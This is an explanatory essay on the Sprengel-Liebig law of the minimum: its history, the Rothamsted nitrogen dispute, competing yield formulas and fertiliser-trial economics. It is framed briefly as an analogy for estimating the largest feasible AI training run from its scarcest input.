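# Liebig's law of the minimum, nutrient co-limitation, and estimates of the largest feasible AI training run

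## What Sprengel and Liebig claimed about the scarcest nutrient

Under the law of the minimum, a living thing's growth at any moment depends only on the resource in shortest supply relative to its needs. A plant needs nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium and a dozen or so other elements, but only the scarcest by this measure limits its growth. The law is usually named after the German chemist Justus von Liebig (1803–1873). It began in farming, and ecologists have since applied it to lakes, oceans and microbes. The formula is growth = min(a, b, c, ...), where each letter is the growth that one resource would support if nothing else ran short, and "min" means the smallest of these values.

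Forecasters of artificial intelligence face the same question when they estimate the largest training run (the computation that turns data into a working model) that any developer could carry out by 2030. Such a run needs power, chips, data and fast enough communication between the chips. One way to forecast its size is to estimate the limit each input would set alone and take the lowest.

The usual picture of the law is a barrel with staves of unequal height, one for each nutrient. The barrel holds water only up to the top of the shortest stave. Only lengthening that stave lets the barrel hold more, and only until another stave becomes the shortest. A Dr Dobeneck, not Liebig, devised the picture, and an American soil textbook had printed it by 1912.

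"Shortest" here means short relative to need. Suppose a sandwich takes two slices of bread and one of cheese, and a kitchen holds ten slices of bread and six of cheese. That is enough for min(10/2, 6/1) = 5 sandwiches. The bread runs out first, even though there is more bread than cheese. Similarly, a soil can supply several times as much nitrogen as phosphorus and still be short of nitrogen, because plants use so much more of it. The calculation also depends on cheese not being able to replace bread. Ecologists call resources that cannot replace one another essential resources, and nitrogen and phosphorus are the standard pair. The rule fails when one resource can replace another, because plenty of the first makes up for a lack of the second.

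### Sprengel's salts

In 1800 few agronomists could have stated the rule, because they did not think of plants as needing separate minerals. They held the humus theory, in which plants fed on extracts of humus, the dark, decayed matter in soil. According to *On the Origin of the Theory of Mineral Nutrition of Plants* (van der Ploeg, Böhm and Kirkham, 1999), they believed that the extracts supplied carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and that a "vital force" inside the plant made everything else, including potassium and silicon, out of those four. On this theory a plant could not run short of potassium, and lime and salts were useful only because they helped humus break down and dissolve.

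The theory's best-known German advocate was Albrecht Thaer, who ran agricultural academies at Celle and later Möglin. In his commentary on a 2025 edition of Liebig's *Organic Chemistry in its Application to Agriculture and Physiology*, Georg Schwedt quotes Thaer's view that humus was the only food, apart from water, that plants found in the soil.

Carl Sprengel (1787–1859), who overturned this, was Thaer's pupil and later his assistant. He advised and managed large estates for years before enrolling at the University of Göttingen at 34 to study natural science. In 1826 he published analyses showing that water draws nitrates, sulfates, chlorides and phosphates out of the humus of various soils. He had already found salts in the ash of plants, and the Swiss naturalist Nicolas-Théodore de Saussure had shown in 1804 that roots take up salts from the soil. Sprengel concluded that plants feed on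 these dissolved salts rather than on the humus itself. Humus still mattered as a carrier and supplier of minerals, according to the University of Göttingen's *History of the Institute of Agricultural Chemistry*.

This was good evidence about what plants contain and what soils offer them, but weaker evidence about what makes plants grow, because Sprengel's work at Göttingen was mainly chemical analysis. He ran his first field trials only after he moved to Braunschweig in 1831. The humus theory also persisted for a long time, and Thaer's textbook came out in English translation as late as 1844.

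Sprengel's statement of the law dates from 1828, in a long article on the substances in topsoil and subsoil, and he reached it while dealing with a practical puzzle. Farmers had begun to spread common salt on their fields, and it helped on some and not on others. Sprengel gave two possible reasons for a failure: either the soil already had enough salt, or one of the other substances the crop needed was missing. He then generalised. When a plant needs 12 substances, it will not grow at all if any one is missing, and it will always grow poorly if any one falls short of the amount that the plant's nature requires. (The 12 seems to be an illustration, since the same article lists 20 elements as plant nutrients.)

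This passage already contains most of the later law. "Required by the nature of the plant" means that scarcity is relative to the plant's need, and the two explanations for why the salt had no effect are the two cases in which a nutrient does not limit growth. Sprengel did not say how much a given shortage reduces growth, or what happens when two substances are in short supply at once.

### Liebig's three propositions

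Liebig came to the subject late and from outside it. He was a professor at Giessen at 21 and one of the most famous chemists in Europe by his mid-thirties, and until 1840 he published nothing on agricultural chemistry. The wording that textbooks quote as his law is from 1855, when Liebig, in *Principles of Agricultural Chemistry*, set out his views in fifty numbered propositions. Later writers lifted three statements from the fifty. In the English edition they are not even neighbours; they stand under numbers 41, 44 and 47. In paraphrase:

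1. If one necessary constituent is absent or deficient and all the others are present, the soil is barren for every crop that cannot live without that constituent.
2. With equal supplies of what plants take from the air, crops are in direct proportion to the minerals supplied in the manure.
3. In a soil already rich in minerals, adding more of the same minerals cannot increase the crop.

The barrel illustrates the first and third propositions well enough. A barrel with a missing stave stays empty, and lengthening a stave that is already tall doesn't help it hold more. Under the second proposition, the crop grows in proportion to the minerals in the manure, so twice the minerals give twice the crop. This proposition refers to the minerals collectively, whereas the barrel singles out the scarcest one. It also needs an upper limit, or it contradicts the third. Liebig supplied one at the end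 of his list, where he condensed all fifty propositions into one and added that the proportionality holds "within certain limits". Yield therefore rises in a straight line until it reaches a plateau, where more of a given nutrient has no effect. Agronomists later proposed rival formulas for the curve, but whether real yields rise in a straight line is a separate question from whether only one nutrient limits them at a time.

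Some of the neighbouring propositions do not fit the barrel. Number 45 mirrors number 44, stating that with equal soil conditions, crops are in proportion to the food that plants draw from the air, by which Liebig meant carbonic acid and ammonia. Read literally, the two together describe multiplication, growth = k × minerals × air food, so doubling either factor doubles the crop. Under the minimum rule, more of one factor can raise the crop only while it is the scarcer of the two. Yet in the same book Liebig wrote that extra minerals cannot raise the crop while the supply from the air stays the same, which agrees with the minimum rule. Number 40 is looser still, because the lack of one constituent makes the others ineffective "or diminishes their efficacy", so they may still have some effect. Liebig also allowed some substitution, since lime and magnesia could partly replace the alkalis (potash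 and soda) in certain plants. He wrote no equation that would have forced him to choose between these readings.

Proposition 41 contains one testable claim, that if phosphate of lime alone increases the crop, phosphate was the only necessary substance in short supply. On this view, the phosphate would have had no effect if any other necessary substance had also been lacking, so no field could yield more with phosphate alone and also yield more with nitrogen alone.

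That inference is too strong even in the barrel model. Phosphate might be the shortest stave and potash only slightly taller, in which case adding phosphate raises the yield a little before lack of potash limits it. Liebig corrected this a few years later in *The Natural Laws of Husbandry* (1863 in English). He wrote that crops "are governed" by the minimum, and that adding the minimum substance raises the crop until that substance is in proper proportion to the next minimum, after which any more is wasted.

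Liebig's example was a turnip trial by a Mr Russell of Craigie House. Two unmanured plots gave 320 and 340 hundredweight of turnips per acre (a hundredweight is 112 pounds, about 51 kg). Three hundredweight of superphosphate, a soluble phosphate fertiliser, raised the yield to 480, but seven gave only 499 and ten gave 490, so the yield had levelled off. Guano, which contains nitrogen and potash as well as phosphate, gave 630, though the dose supplied no more phosphate than two hundredweight of superphosphate. Something other than phosphate had therefore been limiting growth. Liebig admitted that he could not tell whether it was potash or ammonia, and that a few more plots might have settled it. The trial also had no plot with ammonia and no phosphate, so it can't show whether ammonia would have helped only after phosphate was added.

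### Who should have the credit

Accounts of the law's date differ. Schwedt's commentary places it in Liebig's 1840 book. Van der Ploeg and colleagues report that the first edition of that book and several later ones don't discuss the law specifically, that the term *minimo* first appears in 1855, and that Liebig formulated the law clearly only in 1862, in the second volume of the seventh edition. Their dating is more convincing because they give page numbers for 1855 and 1862, while Schwedt gives none for 1840. By their account, the law was not spelled out in any of the more than twenty editions and reprints published by 1848, even though the book made Liebig the public face of mineral nutrition at a time of wide alarm about worn-out soils and famine.

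Sprengel was therefore first by 27 or 34 years, depending on which of Liebig's statements counts. He complained for a long time that Liebig had taken parts of the 1840 book from him without acknowledgement, and Liebig ignored him. It is hard to believe that Liebig did not know Sprengel's work. Sprengel's 1826 article came out in a journal whose editor had supervised Liebig's doctorate, and Liebig published in the same journal that year. In 1835 Liebig published one of Sprengel's papers in a journal he edited. None of this proves that Liebig copied the sentence about the 12 substances. In 1855 he mentioned Sprengel only in passing, referring readers to an old article for his opinion of Sprengel's views. He credited de Saussure and the English chemist Humphry Davy with all that anyone had known of agricultural chemistry before 1840.

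Günter Wendt reopened the question of credit in 1950 with a dissertation on Sprengel, and in 1955 the association of German agricultural research stations responded by founding a Sprengel-Liebig Medal. Van der Ploeg and colleagues want the law renamed the "Sprengel-Liebig Law of the Minimum". The double name seems fair, because Sprengel had the rule first and Liebig added the idea of the next minimum, which Sprengel's passage on salt does not contain.

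### The quarrel over nitrogen

Liebig wrote his fifty propositions to attack John Bennet Lawes, who owned the Rothamsted estate in Hertfordshire and ran field experiments there with Joseph Henry Gilbert, a former student of Liebig's. Lawes and Gilbert had superphosphate from their factory to sell, and Liebig had a patent manure. The two sides argued mainly about a wheat field called Broadbalk, which Lawes first sowed as an experiment in autumn 1843. According to *The Broadbalk Wheat Experiment, Rothamsted, UK*, all or part of the field has grown wheat every year since.

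*The Broadbalk Yields* (Garner and Dyke, 1969) reports the results of the first harvest. The field was in poor condition after four grain crops without manure, and the unmanured wheat yielded 8.2 hundredweight of grain per acre. Fourteen tons of farmyard manure raised the yield to 11.4. The ashes of fourteen tons of manure, which keep the minerals but lose the nitrogen, gave 7.9, no better than the unmanured wheat. Mixtures of mineral salts averaged 9.0. Minerals plus a small dose of ammonium sulphate, containing about 12 pounds of nitrogen, gave 11.4, the same as the farmyard manure. Lawes concluded that wheat yields followed the ammonia, and he quoted against Liebig a sentence from later editions of the 1840 book, to the effect that crops rise and fall in exact proportion to the minerals in the manure.

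Liebig replied that Lawes had taken the sentence out of context, and that he himself had meant only that ammonia does nothing without minerals. His main argument was that Broadbalk was the wrong field. Its unmanured plot had yielded seven crops in a row, averaging 1,125 pounds of grain per acre, with no sign of decline, so he argued that the soil must already have been full of available minerals and that adding more would do nothing. Ammonia, he said, would only use up the minerals sooner. If it made each crop 50% larger, a soil with minerals for twelve ordinary crops would be exhausted in eight years.

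Liebig's argument about the full soil is sound under the minimum rule, but it supports most of Lawes's position. If minerals were plentiful and ammonia raised the crop, then nitrogen was the scarcest nutrient on Broadbalk. Liebig also weakened the argument with a calculation. He wrote that if the soil held enough minerals for fourteen crops, adding one crop's worth could raise the yield by at most a fourteenth, or about 80 pounds of grain. That figure assumes yield is strictly proportional to the supply of minerals, whereas under the minimum rule, adding more of a plentiful nutrient doesn't raise the yield at all.

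The two sides disagreed mainly about how much nitrogen plants get without fertilizer. Liebig believed that the air supplied ammonia to crops everywhere. In a small table, he predicted that excess ammonia without minerals would produce no crop, while excess minerals without added ammonia would still produce an average one. In his scheme, a lack of minerals could stop growth altogether, but added ammonia only sped it up.

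The evidence went against Liebig on nitrogen. Lawes repeated the main treatments on a second field at Rothamsted and on farms in Norfolk and Kent, and others later ran a similar trial at Woburn in Bedfordshire. Garner and Dyke report that nitrogen produced more wheat than minerals at every site. Liebig's patent manure also failed. According to EBSCO's *Liebig Advocates Artificial Fertilizers*, it failed first because he had specified insoluble minerals, which roots could not absorb, and then, after he corrected that, because it contained too little nitrogen. Lawes and Gilbert answered Liebig's book at length in *On some points connected to Agricultural Chemistry* (1856). *Use and Misuse of Nitrogen in Agriculture* (van der Ploeg, Schweigert and Bachmann, 2001) concludes that Sprengel, who had recommended nitrogen fertiliser, was right and Liebig was wrong.

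Liebig was wrong about which nutrient was scarce, but that does not mean he was wrong about the law of the minimum. Long-term results supported his view that minerals also limited yield. Lawes and Gilbert kept the Broadbalk treatments nearly fixed from 1852, and mean grain yields for 1852–1925 were 6.7 hundredweight per acre with no manure, 7.8 with minerals alone, 10.9 with nitrogen alone and 17.6 with both. Nitrogen alone therefore produced over a third less grain than nitrogen with minerals.

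### Four patterns of limitation

Those four Broadbalk treatments (nothing, A, B, and A and B together) make up a factorial experiment, the basic tool for finding out what limits growth. A limiting resource is one whose increase, with all else unchanged, would raise growth. With two resources under test, the results can fall into four main patterns:

- **Single limitation:** growth responds to one resource only.
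- **Serial limitation:** growth responds to a second resource only after the first has been added.
- **Simultaneous co-limitation:** growth responds only when both resources are added together.
- **Independent co-limitation:** growth responds to each of the two resources added alone.

The sandwich kitchen can produce all four. In the table below, "bread" means four extra slices of bread and "cheese" means two extra slices of cheese, which is enough of either ingredient for two more sandwiches. In the last row, every kitchen gets the delivery.

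| Pattern | Stock at the start | Nothing added | Bread | Cheese | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single limitation | 10 bread, 20 cheese | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Serial limitation | 10 bread, 6 cheese | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Simultaneous co-limitation | 10 bread, 5 cheese | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Independent co-limitation | Two kitchens: 10 bread, 20 cheese; 20 bread, 5 cheese | 10 | 12 | 12 | 14 |

One kitchen that follows the minimum rule can produce the first three rows. It cannot produce the fourth, because bread and cheese cannot both run out first. Liebig's proposition 41 rules out this case. Two kitchens with different shortages can produce the fourth row, even though each follows the minimum rule exactly.

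A response to two resources together is synergistic if it exceeds the sum of the responses to each alone. Both the serial row (bread adds 1, cheese adds 0, both add 2) and the simultaneous row show synergy, so synergy alone does not distinguish the two patterns.

Broadbalk is harder to classify than the kitchens. Minerals alone added 1.1 hundredweight, nitrogen alone 4.2 and the two together 10.9, about twice the sum of the separate gains. By the strict definition, this is independent co-limitation with a synergistic response. If 1.1 hundredweight is considered too little to count, it is serial limitation, with nitrogen first. The treatments also changed the soil. In the 1840s ammonium salts alone did well, and those plots showed signs of needing minerals only after several harvests had removed them, so the experiment caused some of the mineral shortage in the long-run averages. Rothamsted's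 "minerals" were phosphorus, potassium, sodium and magnesium applied together, so these four treatments cannot show which of these nutrients the nitrogen-fed wheat lacked.

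## Formulas for yield when several nutrients are scarce

Sprengel and Liebig stated the law in words, and Liebig's wording was ambiguous. To predict a harvest, an agronomist needs an equation that specifies how yield rises as one nutrient increases and how to combine the effects of two nutrients that are both scarce. The choice of curve for each nutrient doesn't determine how to combine the curves, though people often argue about the two as if they were one question.

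As an example, suppose a wheat field would yield 10 tonnes per hectare (t/ha) if no nutrient were scarce. It would yield 60% of that, or 6 t/ha, if only nitrogen were scarce, and 50%, or 5 t/ha, if only phosphorus were scarce. The formulas below give different yields for this field, and different gains from adding nitrogen, phosphorus or both.

### The minimum rule as an equation

In its simplest form the minimum rule is

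Y = min(A, N/n, P/p)

where Y is the yield, A is the potential yield, N and P are the supplies of nitrogen and phosphorus, and n and p are the amounts that each tonne of crop contains. Nijland, Schouls and Goudriaan (2008), in *Integrating the production functions of Liebig, Michaelis–Menten, Mitscherlich and Liebscher*, give typical values. A crop can make at most about 20 grams of dry matter per square metre per day. If nitrogen makes up 2% of the dry matter, full growth takes 0.4 grams of nitrogen per square metre per day. Half that supply gives half the growth, and more than 0.4 grams adds nothing.

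The example field yields 5.0 t/ha under this rule because phosphorus is the scarcer nutrient, and adding only nitrogen would not raise the yield. If the farmer raises only phosphorus, to 90% of what full growth needs, the yield rises only to 6.0 t/ha because nitrogen then becomes limiting. Raising both to 90% gives 9.0 t/ha.

The straight lines assume that the crop takes up all of the scarce nutrient and that every tonne of crop contains the same amount of it. The second assumption is only roughly true. Nijland and colleagues report that the nitrogen content of a plant can vary from about 1% to 4%, so a plant short of nitrogen can make more dry matter from each gram of nitrogen.

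The minimum rule does not require yield to rise in a straight line with each nutrient. Nijland and Schouls (1997), in *The Relation between Crop Yield, Nutrient Uptake, Nutrient Surplus and Nutrient Application*, point out that even in the barrel picture, the volume of water is proportional to the height of the shortest stave only if the barrel has the right shape. They take the essential assumption to be that nutrients cannot replace one another. Paris (1992), in *The von Liebig hypothesis*, kept the minimum but replaced each straight line with a curve that flattens gradually, and found that this version fit one well-known set of maize trials best. On the example field, his version gives the same four yields as the straight lines, because the 60% and 50% already describe what each nutrient would allow by itself.

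The British plant physiologist F. F. Blackman (1905), in *Optima and Limiting Factors*, applied the same idea to rates. He took it as an axiom that a process that depends on several factors can go no faster than the slowest factor allows. He listed five factors for photosynthesis: carbon dioxide, water, light, chlorophyll and temperature. This extended the rule from supplies that a plant uses up, such as phosphate, to conditions such as temperature. Kormondy (1965), in *Physical and Chemical Environment*, reprinted the paper and credited Blackman with extending Liebig's law to cases where too much of a factor, rather than too little, limits growth.

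Blackman also noted that when a rate on a graph climbs quickly and then suddenly levels off, another factor has probably become limiting. In an experiment by Reinke, photosynthesis in the waterweed *Elodea* rose in proportion to the light and then stayed level while the light increased another tenfold. Blackman thought the rate was then probably limited by how fast carbon dioxide could reach the plant. Kreusler found almost no gain from warming a bramble shoot above 15°C. Blackman's collaborator Gabrielle Matthaei showed that this was because the light was too weak for the shoot to benefit from more warmth, not because 15°C was the best temperature for brambles.

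Harvests rarely show such a sudden stop, because a harvest adds up growth over a whole season and a whole field. Nitrogen may limit growth on a clear day and light on a cloudy one, and the soil varies from one spot to the next. Even if every spot follows the minimum rule exactly on every day, averaging many sharp bends at different nutrient levels produces a smooth curve. *Reconciling the von Liebig and Differentiable Crop Production Functions* (Berck and Helfand, 1990) derives smooth yield curves this way from straight lines with plateaus. A smooth curve from a field trial is therefore weak evidence against the minimum rule.

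### Mitscherlich's curve of diminishing returns

Eilhard Alfred Mitscherlich (1874–1956), a German soil scientist, took the smooth curve as the basic law. According to Sheudzhen, Rukhovich and colleagues (2017), in *Von J. v. Liebig bis E. A. Mitscherlich. Die Grundlage ressourceneffizienter Pflanzenernährung*, he first published it in 1909, in a paper on the law of the minimum and the law of diminishing returns. Against Sprengel and Liebig, he held that yield depends on all the growth factors at once. For one nutrient his law is

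dy/dx = c(A − y)

Here y is the yield, x is the amount of the nutrient, A is the highest yield that more of this nutrient could produce, and c measures how strongly the nutrient acts. Each extra kilogram closes the same fraction of the remaining gap between y and A. The solution, counting the nutrient already in the soil as part of x, is

y = A(1 − e^(−cx))

where e is about 2.718. The curve rises steeply at first and approaches A without ever reaching it.

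Mitscherlich's value for phosphate was 0.6 per 100 kg per hectare, in the version of the formula that uses powers of ten. At that value, 100 kg of phosphate closes 75% of the remaining gap. On the example field, it would take about 116 kg to raise phosphorus from 50% of full sufficiency to 90%, and the next 116 kg would raise it only to 98%.

Mitscherlich believed that c was a constant for each nutrient, the same in every crop. He concluded that all crops use the phosphate in soil equally well, and called the opposite view a fable. In 1947 he and S. Gericke published what they took to be confirmation from more than 27,000 German field trials. In *Critical Remarks Concerning the Validity of the Mitscherlich Effect Law*, van der Paauw objected that averages over so many trials should lie almost exactly on the curve if the law is true. The averages were close to the curve, but for most crops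 they were not nearly close enough. When he let c vary, the best values for phosphate ranged from 0.35 to 0.60 in seven of the eight crops he tested, and he found no plausible value for clover. His objection is convincing, but it counts more against a constant c than against the curve. Potatoes fitted the curve well, with c at 0.40.

### Multiplying the curves

In 1918 the mathematician Bernhard Baule extended Mitscherlich's law to several nutrients by multiplying the curves together. For nitrogen and phosphorus,

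Y = A × (1 − e^(−c₁N)) × (1 − e^(−c₂P))

Each bracket is the fraction of the potential yield that one nutrient would allow if the other were plentiful. The example field therefore yields 10 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3.0 t/ha. Under this rule, every nutrient below its best level reduces the yield, so no single nutrient limits growth. Nutrients can also partly make up for each other. A field with nitrogen at 75% and phosphorus at 40% would yield the same 3.0 t/ha.

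The table gives the yield in t/ha under both rules when the farmer raises one nutrient or both to 90%.

| Treatment | Minimum rule | Product rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Nitrogen raised to 90% | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Phosphorus raised to 90% | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Both raised to 90% | 9.0 | 8.1 |

Both rules give a synergistic response, so observing one does not refute the minimum rule. Under the product rule, nitrogen alone adds 1.5 and phosphorus alone adds 2.4, which makes 3.9, while the two together add 5.1. Under the minimum rule, nitrogen alone adds nothing, phosphorus alone adds 1.0, and the two together add 4.0. The joint gain therefore exceeds the sum of the separate gains by 3.0 under the minimum rule, compared with 1.2 under the product rule.

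As the row for nitrogen shows, adding only the less scarce nutrient does nothing under the minimum rule but raises the yield by half under the product rule. Adding only phosphorus is a poor test because it raises the yield under both rules. An experiment to distinguish the rules therefore has to include the less scarce nutrient by itself, at a dose large enough to produce a visible effect if the product rule is right.

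Uneven ground can still mislead the experimenter, because different parts of a field may be short of different nutrients. If half the field has nitrogen at 60% and phosphorus at 50%, and the other half has the reverse, the minimum rule gives an average yield of 5.0 t/ha with nothing added, 5.5 with either nutrient alone and 9.0 with both.

The product rule can also be checked without estimating A or c. In the *Liebig's Law* formula for two nutrients, the yield with both equals the yield with the first alone times the yield with the second alone, divided by the yield with neither. For the example field that is 4.5 × 5.4 / 3.0 = 8.1, as in the table. Broadbalk's long-run averages for minerals alone, nitrogen alone and neither predict 7.8 × 10.9 / 6.7, or about 12.7 hundredweight of wheat per acre, for the two together, but the actual average was 17.6. The minimum rule allows for the large joint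 gain, but on uniform ground it can't explain why minerals alone added 1.1. Neither formula fits all four averages, although the treatments had also changed the soil.

At first not everyone saw the product rule as a rival to the law of the minimum. Rodewald (1918), in *Der Vegetationsversuch*, called Mitscherlich's equation the best available expression of the "so-called" law. Some later writers also spoke of Liebig and Mitscherlich versions of one law, so readers can't always tell from the name alone which formula an author means.

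Arthur Wallace, an American plant scientist, later promoted a product rule under the name "law of the maximum". He counted about 70 growth factors, including salinity and soil structure, gave each a score from 0 to 1 and multiplied the scores. If 70 factors each scored 0.99, the yield would be 49% of its potential under the product rule, compared with 99% under the minimum rule.

Nijland and Schouls quote Wallace's view that severe deficiencies usually follow Liebig's pattern and slight ones Mitscherlich's. He may be right, but a severe shortage can look like Liebig's pattern even where the product rule holds, which could explain some of the difference. If phosphorus on the example field were at 5%, raising nitrogen from 60% to 90% would add only 0.15 t/ha under the product rule, and few field trials could detect such a small gain.

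### Liebscher's law of the optimum

In 1895, before Blackman or Mitscherlich published their laws, the German agronomist Georg Liebscher proposed that adding a scarce input raises yield more when the other inputs are near their best levels. Both rules in the table fit his proposal when gains are measured in tonnes. Under the product rule, raising phosphorus from 50% to 90% adds 2.4 t/ha when nitrogen is at 60% and 3.6 t/ha when nitrogen is at 90%. Under the minimum rule, the gains are 1.0 and 4.0 t/ha.

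The rules differ in the percentage increases they predict. Under the product rule, the extra phosphorus raises the yield by 80% whatever the nitrogen level. This follows directly from multiplying the curves, but Nijland and Schouls find it implausible that the percentage would stay constant. Under the minimum rule, the increase is 20% when nitrogen is at 60%, and 80% when nitrogen is at 90%.

Liebscher worked from trial results and apparently never wrote an equation. Nijland and Schouls proposed one for him, in which reciprocals add up:

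1/Y = 1/A + 1/(aN) + 1/(bP)

The constants a and b measure how much crop each nutrient yields when it is very scarce. Y can be thought of as a speed of growth, so that 1/Y is the time the crop needs to make one tonne. The crop needs some time even with plenty of everything, and each shortage adds its own delay. Relieving either shortage therefore always raises the yield, but by less if the other delay is long.

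On the example field this formula gives 3.8 t/ha with nothing added, 4.7 with more nitrogen, 5.6 with more phosphorus and 8.2 with both. The extra phosphorus raises the yield by 50% when nitrogen is at 60% and by 73% when nitrogen is at 90%, so the formula's results fall between those of the other two. Because it also gives a clear gain from nitrogen alone, a response to the less scarce nutrient on uniform ground is evidence against the minimum rule but doesn't show that the product rule is correct. For Broadbalk, adding reciprocals gives about 14.1 hundredweight with both treatments, which is closer to 17.6 than the product rule's result but still well short of it.

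### One model that produces all the curves

Nijland and colleagues showed that these formulas can describe the same kind of plant. They developed an unpublished idea of the Dutch agronomist C. T. de Wit (1924–1993), who had pictured the crop as a vessel in which dissolved nutrients react to form plant matter.

Consider nitrogen alone. The water in the soil holds a stock of dissolved nitrogen. Fertiliser and decaying matter add to it, while the crop's uptake and losses such as leaching reduce it. The growth rate r depends on the stock N through the equation that Leonor Michaelis and Maud Menten published for enzymes in 1913:

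r = m × N/(K + N)

Here m is the maximum growth rate and K is the stock at which growth reaches half of m. The equation describes a curve that bends gradually.

A farmer, however, controls the supply, not the stock. Suppose roots take up nitrogen very readily and almost none leaches away. While nitrogen is scarce, the crop takes up whatever arrives, so growth is proportional to supply. Once supply exceeds what the crop can use at its maximum rate, the surplus builds up in the soil. Growth plotted against supply therefore follows Liebig's straight line and plateau, even though the roots still respond to the stock along a smooth curve. If most of the nitrogen leaches away instead, the stock stays proportional to the supply, so the harvest also follows a smooth curve when plotted against supply.

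How sharply the response bends depends only on the highest ratio of uptake to loss that the system can reach. The initial straight part of the response, if extended, would reach the maximum growth rate at a certain supply. At that supply, the crop actually grows at 100% of the maximum rate if there are no losses, about 91% if the ratio is 100, and about 59% if the ratio is 1. As the ratio approaches zero, growth approaches 50%, the value for the plain Michaelis–Menten curve. Mitscherlich's curve gives 63% at the same point.

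For two nutrients the growth equation becomes

1/r = 1/m + 1/(aN) + 1/(bP) + 1/(kNP)

where N and P are now the stocks of nitrogen and phosphorus, and k sets the strength of the last term, in which the nutrients multiply. If k is very large, the last term vanishes and the reciprocals add up as in the formula that Nijland and Schouls proposed for Liebscher. If k equals ab/m, the equation is exactly a product of two Michaelis–Menten curves, which has the same structure as Baule's product. At still smaller values of k the multiplication dominates, and at low stocks growth is close to kNP. The 2008 paper treats this last case as de Wit's variant of Mitscherlich and places Liebscher somewhere between it, the added reciprocals and Liebig. The model reproduces how the nutrients combine in Mitscherlich's law, but it doesn't produce his exponential curve exactly.

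All these versions shift towards Liebig's pattern when uptake is fast and losses are small. Even if two nutrients multiply each other's effects at the root, the crop can't contain more of either than the soil supplies, and this limit produces the minimum rule. So two experimenters studying the same plants could support different formulas if one measures concentrations around the roots and the other measures fertiliser applied to the field.

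The model is flexible enough to fit many patterns of data, so a good fit is only weak evidence for it. Nijland and colleagues adjusted it by trial and error to match published results for French beans and grass, judged the match by eye, and said this was an illustration, not a validation. They concluded that the model could fit the data without a multiplying term, although the settings they list for the grass trials include one.

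In *On the mechanistic foundation and limit of Liebig's law of the minimum*, Tang and Riley (2021) derived the minimum rule from the law of mass action, which states that the rate of a chemical reaction is proportional to the product of the concentrations of the reacting substances. *Finding Liebig's law of the minimum* (2021) calls the rule a crude approximation to mass action and finds two other approximations more accurate, including on data for algae and plants.

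### De Wit's argument about efficiency

Zoebl's *Controversies Around Resource Use Efficiency in Agriculture* (1996) summarises an argument that de Wit based on Liebscher's law in 1992. De Wit held that farmers get more crop from each unit of most inputs as yields rise, and that Liebscher's law matters more in modern agriculture than diminishing returns. If he was right, intensive farming on good land could waste less fertiliser per tonne of grain than light fertilising everywhere.

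In all the formulas above, one input becomes more productive when the others improve. For example, phosphorus adds more tonnes when nitrogen is at 90% than when it is at 60%. This is easily confused with the stronger claim that raising all inputs together, in fixed proportion, gives a more than proportional gain. The formulas differ on whether that claim holds.

Suppose nitrogen and phosphorus on the example field are each at only 10%, and the farmer doubles the supply of both. Under the minimum rule with straight lines, the yield doubles from 1.0 to 2.0 t/ha. Under Baule's product, it rises from 0.10 to 0.36 t/ha, a more than 3.5-fold increase. When the reciprocals add, it rises from 0.53 to 1.0 t/ha, slightly less than double. Only the product rule gives increasing returns here, because its starting yield is close to zero, and its returns also diminish at higher supplies.

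Nijland and Schouls argued against the stronger claim. In the data they re-examined, yield seldom accelerated when several nutrients rose together; usually each further dose added less than the one before. They also thought de Wit's reaction vessel was too uniform to represent a field, where a spot rich in nitrogen may be poor in phosphorus. The dispute mattered for policy because European governments were looking for ways to cut both surplus crops and pollution. Under Mitscherlich's model, the best way to cut production is to retire the poorest fields and keep fertilising the rest heavily, while under the model that adds reciprocals, it may be better to keep every field in use and fertilise all of them less.

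In their 2008 paper, which grew out of de Wit's manuscript, Nijland and colleagues expected increasing returns in only a few cases. Increasing returns are possible on poor sandy soils that lose much of their nutrients to leaching, if plants respond to nitrogen and phosphorus together by growing more roots. They can also appear on soils that bind phosphate chemically, because the soil binds the first doses before any reach the crop. At the fertiliser rates usual in Western Europe, Nijland and colleagues expected hardly any increasing returns, whichever formula describes the roots.

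## Fertiliser trials on single crops

The formulas make different predictions about what happens when a farmer adds only the less scarce nutrient, and field trials can test those predictions. Researchers usually grow one variety of one crop on dozens of small plots, give the plots different combinations of two inputs, and weigh the harvest. They then fit competing formulas to the yields.

Economists have repeatedly used one set of such trials. Between 1969 and 1972, researchers in several western US states grew maize, wheat, cotton, sugar beet and other crops with varying amounts of irrigation and nitrogen, and Roger Hexem and Earl Heady published the plot data in 1978. A typical trial had five levels of water and five of nitrogen. The researchers tested only 13 of the 25 possible combinations, each on two or four plots, for a total of 44 plots. Many pairs of plots differ in only one input,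 so their yields show whether extra water helps when nitrogen stays the same.

### What the choice of formula costs a farmer

Agricultural economists traditionally described yields in fertiliser trials with polynomials, most commonly a quadratic, in which yield rises along a parabola, peaks and then falls. *Testing a von Liebig Crop Response Function against Polynomial Specifications* (Ackello-Ogutu, Paris and Williams, 1985) summarises the criticisms that polynomials assume that one nutrient can substitute for another and that they lead to recommendations of too much fertiliser.

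A maize trial at Colby, Kansas, shows how much money can depend on this. Grimm, Paris and Williams (1987), in *A von Liebig Model for Water and Nitrogen Crop Response*, fitted the minimum rule to the yields and got, in rounded figures,

Y = min(2,246 + 453W, 1,954 + 51N, 9,047)

where Y is pounds of grain per acre, W is acre-inches of irrigation water and N is pounds of nitrogen per acre. The first two terms start above zero because the soil already holds some water and nitrogen. With 10 acre-inches of water and 100 pounds of nitrogen, the water allows about 6,800 pounds of grain and the nitrogen about 7,000, so the crop yields 6,800 and more nitrogen would do nothing. The plateau of 9,047 begins at 15 acre-inches and 140 pounds of nitrogen (157 kg/ha).

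The quadratic fitted to the same plots peaks at 296 pounds of nitrogen. The last pounds cost more than the grain they add, so its most profitable rates at the study's prices are lower, at 254 pounds of nitrogen and 22.5 acre-inches of water. Going up to these rates from 140 pounds and 15 acre-inches costs about $52 an acre, and adds no grain if the plateau is real. If the quadratic is right, stopping at the lower rates gives up about $74 an acre in profit. So a farmer who is unsure which formula is right, and who doesn't pay for the pollution, has some reason to over-fertilise.

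Polynomials tend to give higher fertiliser recommendations because a parabola can't rise steeply and then level off. When yields follow that pattern, the fitted parabola passes below the corner where they level off and peaks well beyond it. At 15 acre-inches and 140 pounds, the quadratic predicts only about 7,400 pounds of grain, about 1,600 less than the minimum rule. A few extra plots near the corner would therefore be a good way to choose between the two models.

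### Tests of one formula against another

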